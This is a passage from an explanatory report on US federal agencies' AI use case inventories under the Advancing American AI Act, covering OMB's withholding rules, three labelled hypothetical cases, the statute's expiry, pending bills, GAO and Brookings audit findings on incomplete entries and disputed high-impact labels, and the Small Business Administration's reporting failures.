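The Act also requires agencies to share their inventories with one another where practicable. In 2024 OMB assigned the coordination to the Chief AI Officers Council, but the 2025 instructions do not mention it. OMB confirmed that agencies have to report only to OMB, according to Government Executive (2026). In practice, agencies share their inventories mostly by publishing them, but an agency cannot learn this way about a use that another has withheld.

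### What an agency may withhold

An agency can leave a use case out of its public inventory only if publishing it would conflict with law or government-wide policy. OMB gives the example of the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions, which protect things like personal privacy, trade secrets and some law enforcement methods. If the law protects only certain details, the agency must remove those and publish the rest.

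OMB also bars agencies from withholding a use because the public never deals with it directly, or to hide inefficiency, legal violations or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment. These rules are good, but each agency applies them to itself, and readers can't challenge the omission of a use they don't know about.

The 2024 instructions required agencies to justify each use they withheld from their public inventories and to publish aggregate figures on such uses. The 2025 instructions contain neither requirement, although agencies must still send the withheld entries to OMB. If an agency has waived safeguards for withheld uses, the 2025 instructions also require it to publish the number of those uses and the number of safeguards waived for each.

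### Three invented examples

The following cases are invented, and the judgments in them apply OMB's 2025 rules.

A small agency buys a transcription feature for its video meetings, and twelve offices use it to produce minutes. The use counts as deployed even though the AI came as part of a larger product. Transcribing virtual meetings is on the list of common uses, so the agency certifies it once for all twelve offices. Later, one office starts using the feature to summarize interviews with people who have applied for hardship payments. Interviews are also on the list, but if officials decide applications mainly from the summaries without checking the recordings, the output is a principal basis for decisions about access to a government program. That office's use is then high-impact and needs an individual entry.

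At another agency, a contractor builds a model that scores disability claims by how likely they are to qualify. The project begins as a study with a university, but it is meant to produce a tool for the agency, so the research exclusion does not apply and the agency lists it at the pre-deployment stage. When two field offices begin testing the model, the agency changes the stage to pilot. The agency reports that the model uses personal information from past claims and uses age as a variable.

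Examiners usually deny claims with low scores and seldom look further, so the agency marks the use as high-impact. Once it deploys the model nationally, it has to complete the nine additional fields. If it has no process for people to appeal, it must create one, obtain a waiver from its chief AI officer or stop using the model. Expecting appeals to be expensive is not enough for a waiver, unless the agency can show in writing that providing them would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations.

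In the third case, investigators in a civilian department use face-matching software to identify suspects. The department is not part of the intelligence community and the software is not part of a national security system, so the use belongs in the inventory. OMB presumes that identifying criminal suspects is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for what the investigators do. The department sends OMB a complete entry.

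The department then reviews the public version field by field. Its lawyers conclude that describing the software's outputs and image sources would help suspects evade it, and that the law protects those details from disclosure, so the department removes them. It still publishes the name of the use, the bureau responsible, its high-impact status and the answers about safeguards. One answer shows that the department has not finished its impact assessment. The department cannot withhold that answer because it is embarrassing.

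### When the duty expires

Section 7225 requires OMB's director to act within 60 days of enactment "and continuously thereafter for a period of 5 years". The five years end on 23 December 2027 if they run from enactment, or on 21 February 2028 if they run from the end of the 60 days, which fits the word "thereafter" slightly better. The contract and pilot sections don't have this ambiguity because they expressly expire five years after enactment.

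When the statutory duty to compile inventories ends could affect the 2027 inventory. If OMB repeated its 2025 calendar, agencies would submit their inventories one day before the earlier possible end date and publish them five weeks after it. OMB's instructions have no end date, and the Act would not prevent OMB from still requiring inventories after the statutory duty ends.

Executive Order 13960 would still require many agencies to publish inventories, unless a president revoked it. But the order is narrower than the Act, so several parts of the current system would depend on OMB policy alone, including inventories from independent regulatory agencies and the reporting of common commercial uses, research projects and sensitive uses. The additional questions about high-impact AI already depend on OMB policy. A new OMB director could drop any of these requirements with a new memorandum.

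The Federal Reserve Board, an independent regulator, already relies on a different legal basis for its inventory. Its *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) cites the AI in Government Act and M-25-21, but not the Advancing American AI Act. The AI in Government Act will still require OMB to update its guidance after 2027, but it requires agencies to publish plans for complying with that guidance, not inventories. The Board's inventory would therefore last only as long as OMB kept asking for one.

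Two bills that could have extended the duty died when the previous Congress ended in January 2025. The Senate's *PREPARED for AI Act* (2024), which Senator Peters reported on 16 December 2024, covered how the government buys and uses AI. The House's *Federal A.I. Governance and Transparency Act of 2024* (2024) would have added a subchapter on AI governance to title 44 of the U.S. Code.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a newer bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (H.R. 8516), on 27 April 2026. It would write chief AI officers and their council into law and make them responsible for overseeing agency inventories. It would also require GAO to include an inventory of each agency's AI uses in a report due within two years. The bill's provisions on agency AI leadership refer only to "existing requirements" to inventory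 and publish use cases, and do not extend section 7225. If Congress passed these provisions but let section 7225 expire, the officers would enforce whatever the executive order and OMB still required.

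## What auditors and researchers found

The Act sets no penalty, so an agency that ignores the inventory requirement risks little more than criticism. OMB collects the inventories and can press an agency for a missing one. GAO and the inspectors general can investigate and make recommendations, but cannot force an agency to follow them. Congress can demand answers or pass another law. Outside readers have to rely on what agencies publish.

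GAO has done the most systematic checking. It published its main audit in December 2023. It began that audit on its own authority rather than at Congress's request, according to FedScoop's *GAO preparing report on agency artificial intelligence use case inventories*.

An agency can fail to report its AI uses properly by publishing its inventory late or not at all, getting the contents wrong, or giving a risky use the wrong label. Incomplete entries are the easiest failure to prove because anyone can compare a published spreadsheet with OMB's form, but uses left out of the inventory are much harder to find.

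### Missing and late inventories

Agencies were already having trouble with AI inventories before the Act. In 2022, Stanford researchers reviewed how the government was carrying out the AI requirements in earlier statutes and executive orders, and found compliance problems in the first year of inventories, FedScoop reported. The Act put into law an inventory requirement that agencies had not fully met under an executive order.

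GAO examined 23 of the 24 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, all except the Defense Department. It used inventories for fiscal year 2022, which ended before the Advancing American AI Act passed, so its audit is also mainly evidence about the earlier rules. Twenty agencies reported AI uses and three reported none. The three missing from GAO's table are the Department of Housing and Urban Development, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration (SBA).

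The SBA did have a reportable use. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* found in May 2026 that the agency had adopted a machine learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loans. The 2023 audit made no recommendation to the SBA. GAO had compared agencies' inventories with the reporting instructions, a method that works badly when an agency has no inventory.

More agencies now report their AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 21 agencies with listed uses in 2023 and 41 in 2025, nine of them for the first time. But the table in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* does not distinguish agencies with nothing to report from agencies that failed to report, so the absence of the SBA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could mean either.

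Nobody appears to have measured lateness across the government. The known delays for 2025 are fairly short, at about two weeks for the EPA and six for the SBA. Even short delays can distort the government-wide figures. OMB's first count for 2024 included 227 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses, according to MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700*. By 23 January 2025 the number had risen to 351. The increase of 124 matches the number OMB lists for the Justice Department, so the first count probably left out that department's inventory.

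### Incomplete and inaccurate entries

For its 2023 audit, GAO checked each inventory against the Chief Information Officers Council's 2021 instructions. Only five of the 20 inventories had all the required information for every use, and the other 15 had gaps or errors. Some omitted what stage a use had reached or whether the agency could release the entry, and two included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. The stage was unknown for 346 of the 1,241 uses, more than a quarter, so readers could not tell whether the AI was running or only planned.

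GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including one to each of the 15 agencies with a flawed inventory. By August 2024 GAO had closed four of the 35, none of them about inventories. The Departments of Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs had sent in their 2023 inventories, but GAO found that both still lacked required information. The EPA said it had updated its inventory but did not give GAO a copy.

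Several agencies promised that their 2024 inventories would fix the problems. Those inventories came out after the status notes, so GAO may have closed more recommendations since then. A recommendation can also stay open after an agency has done the work if GAO has not confirmed it, so anyone judging a particular agency should check both its current status with GAO and the inventory itself.

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some required information about managing risks. It counted an answer such as "in process" as missing if the AI was already deployed.

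The Brookings figure is compatible with agencies having most of the safeguards in place, because an entry with one unfinished answer counts the same as an entry with none finished. The form has nine fields for these uses. If agencies completed each field for 80% of uses and the gaps fell at random, only about 13% of uses would have all nine answers, though real gaps probably cluster in particular offices.

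The figures in the CIO Council's *AI in Action* look much better than those from Brookings. Agencies reported that by 16 December 2024 they had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses, and independent evaluations for more than 70%. These figures do not contradict Brookings, because they cover an earlier year and measure each safeguard separately.

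Agencies first published their 2025 inventories around January 2026 but had until 3 April to put the safeguards in place, so an unfinished assessment in January did not yet break OMB's rules. Several agencies added detail around the April deadline, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The Brookings result is good evidence that readers usually cannot confirm that every safeguard exists, but weaker evidence of how many are missing.

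Some entries have become less informative. Sorelle Friedler, a Haverford College computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs described its protections for veterans in less detail in 2025 than in 2024. Friedler acknowledged that the department might still be taking the same care but publishing less about it. The change matters because Veterans Affairs has 215 of the government's 445 high-impact uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*.

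### Disputed risk labels

Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name to see how the change from M-24-10 to M-25-21 affected risk labels. Of the matched uses that had been labeled rights-impacting or safety-impacting, 175 became high-impact and 32 lost their higher-risk label. Another eight uses had no higher-risk label in 2024 but became high-impact in 2025. The true numbers may be higher because Brookings could not match uses that agencies had renamed.

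Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including machine learning to triage threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency justified the new label by saying that the AI's output was not a principal basis for a decision. The new labels are not necessarily wrong, since OMB had changed the test, but that change removed safeguards from some uses that agencies had considered risky a year earlier.

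Disagreements between offices applying the same rules are better evidence of misclassification. The Justice Department uses PATTERN to predict whether prisoners will reoffend, and the tool has previously played a part in decisions about early release. One office listed it as high-impact and another as not high-impact, although Brookings says they apparently use it for the same purpose. If so, one of the labels must be wrong.

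Brookings also contrasts two Homeland Security agencies. Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed the high-impact label when an output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection kept the label for uses whose output was not the "sole basis". This example is less convincing, because an output can be the principal basis for a decision without being the sole basis.

Agencies across the government listed 110 AI uses that were presumed to be high-impact but that they determined were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, who carried out the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that many agencies relied on the "principal basis" test, which Wirtschafter called "extremely narrow". Friedler argued that the test could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. AI often informs a human decision, and it is easier to tell whether it played any part in the decision than whether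 it was the main basis for it.

Agencies have explanations for the contested labels. NASA, for example, said it had initially identified three uses as potentially high-impact but decided after a thorough assessment that they did not meet the criteria. It also said strict safety standards for human spaceflight keep most of its AI in research. This account is plausible, but a reader of the inventory cannot check it. An auditor can therefore reasonably use the number of contested labels to decide where to look, but it is a poor estimate of how many labels are wrong.

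### Why the totals mislead

Government-wide totals are a bad measure of both compliance and AI use. The 2022 row in the table comes from GAO's audit of large civilian agencies, and the later rows come from OMB's consolidated public lists.

| Inventory | AI uses | Agencies listing uses | Uses in a higher-risk category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,241 | 20 | No category yet |
| 2023 | 710 | 21 | No category yet |
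| 2024, first count | 1,757 | 37 | 227 |
| 2024, updated count | 2,133 | 41 | 351 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 41 | 445 |

The number of entries appears to fall after 2022 partly because GAO counted entries that agencies had submitted to OMB, whereas the 2023 total covers only public ones.

Published estimates of the growth in reported AI uses in 2025 differ because they start from different 2024 counts. Government Executive reported a 105% increase from the first count of 1,757, which FedScoop had published when only 37 agencies were on the list. Brookings reported a 69% increase from the updated count of 2,133. The lower figure is better because the higher one includes uses that were missing from the first 2024 count as if they were new in 2025.

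Counts of agencies also vary. Government Executive counted 56 submitting agencies for 2025, while Brookings counted 41 that listed individual uses. The other 15 probably include agencies that reported only common commercial products. For example, the U.S. International Trade Commission reported no uses beyond commercial tools such as Microsoft's Copilot in its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026).

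NASA's figures show how much the reporting rules affect the total. The agency listed 18 uses of AI in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much. It had started including research and development projects that it previously left out. NASA had reported 390 uses in 2022, according to GAO, so most of its apparent growth looks like a return to an earlier way of counting. Without NASA in either year, the government's total rose by 51% from 2024 to 2025.

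The total of 3,611 uses also undercounts some AI, because it excludes everyday commercial tools that agencies reported collectively. These may be the most widely used AI in government. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said more than three quarters of the large agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Such a chatbot may be left out of the total even though a small experiment counts as one use.

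Agencies also divide their work into entries differently. Brookings learned from interviews with federal employees that some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R as AI uses, and some listed the same tool several times for different offices. Many entries are not yet in use. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counted 1,818 deployed or piloted uses, about half the total, and roughly 9% of entries were for retired uses.

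Federal agencies' use of AI has almost certainly grown. In a July 2025 report, GAO reviewed the inventories of 11 of 12 selected agencies and found that their generative AI uses increased about ninefold from 2023 to 2024. GAO selected agencies that had publicly reported generative AI, so the rate does not apply to the whole government, but changes in how agencies count research are unlikely to explain an increase that large.

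### The Small Business Administration

The Small Business Administration (SBA) at first had no public inventory, and the one it later published was late and disputed. Its officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they had believed the agency had no AI uses to report for 2021 through 2023. They had missed a fraud tool because they had not asked about AI uses outside the Office of the Chief Information Officer. In 2024 the SBA introduced a central form for offices across the agency to submit their AI uses.

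The form apparently worked, because the SBA compiled an internal list of 21 uses that year. The agency said on its website that it would publish an inventory by December 2024, but none appeared. Officials could not tell GAO why, or whether the agency had sent the list to OMB. The responsible staff had left, and the agency had no record of key decisions or procedures.

In March 2025 the SBA paused all its AI uses while it reviewed them against new executive orders and priorities. It published its first inventory on 12 March 2026, listing seven uses that it had begun as pilots or earlier-stage projects in 2025. The 21 older uses may never appear in a public inventory, because the SBA had not published an earlier inventory from which it could list them as retired.

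GAO recommended in May 2026 that the SBA write policies and procedures for its AI inventory, assign responsibility for it and document important decisions. The recommendation addresses the SBA's failure to keep track of what it was supposed to do with the AI uses it had found in 2024. The SBA agreed with the recommendation.

In an advisory released in September, the SBA's inspector general also found that the agency had no finished AI strategy, no policy on generative AI and no process for identifying high-impact uses (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). The agency had not convened its AI governance board, although officials had told GAO in April that an AI governance council was helping to run pilots.

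The advisory also found that the inventory omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. They may be right if investigators examine each flagged loan independently, but the pilot belongs in the inventory either way.

Bracken connects the advisory to a $300,000 contract that the SBA signed with the software company Palantir in January 2026 for a fraud prevention pilot. If this is the same project, the SBA could argue that it began too late for the 2025 inventory. But that would not excuse leaving it out for long, because the duty is continuous.

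The inspector general made six recommendations, including that the SBA collect AI uses from the whole agency, update the inventory at least once a year and identify high-impact uses more reliably. The SBA agreed to all six. Its deputy chief information officer, Douglas Robertson, acknowledged that the agency had not met every OMB requirement and said it was "actively working" on the necessary structures. The inspector general will close the recommendations after seeing evidence that the agency has carried them out.

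Two House bills responded to GAO's findings. Representative Hillary Scholten, a Michigan Democrat and one of the recipients of GAO's report, introduced H.R. 8664 the day the report came out. The *Small Business Administration Artificial Intelligence Adoption Reporting Act of 2026* would require the SBA to carry out GAO's recommendation and, within 45 days, give Congress a plan for complying with section 7225. It contains no penalty either. Policy Soup's *H.R. 8664 (119th) Congressional Activities* lists the bill as still in committee.

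H.R. 8881, from Representatives Brad Finstad, a Minnesota Republican, and George Latimer, a New York Democrat, has advanced further. The House Small Business Committee approved it unanimously in May, according to FedScoop's *House lawmakers seek more AI transparency from the SBA*, and the House passed it on 23 June. It would require a yearly report to the House and Senate small business committees on the SBA's AI uses, their risks and benefits, and the need for human involvement, according to FedScoop's *House passes bill to force SBA’s hand on AI reporting*. The Senate does not appear to have acted on it.
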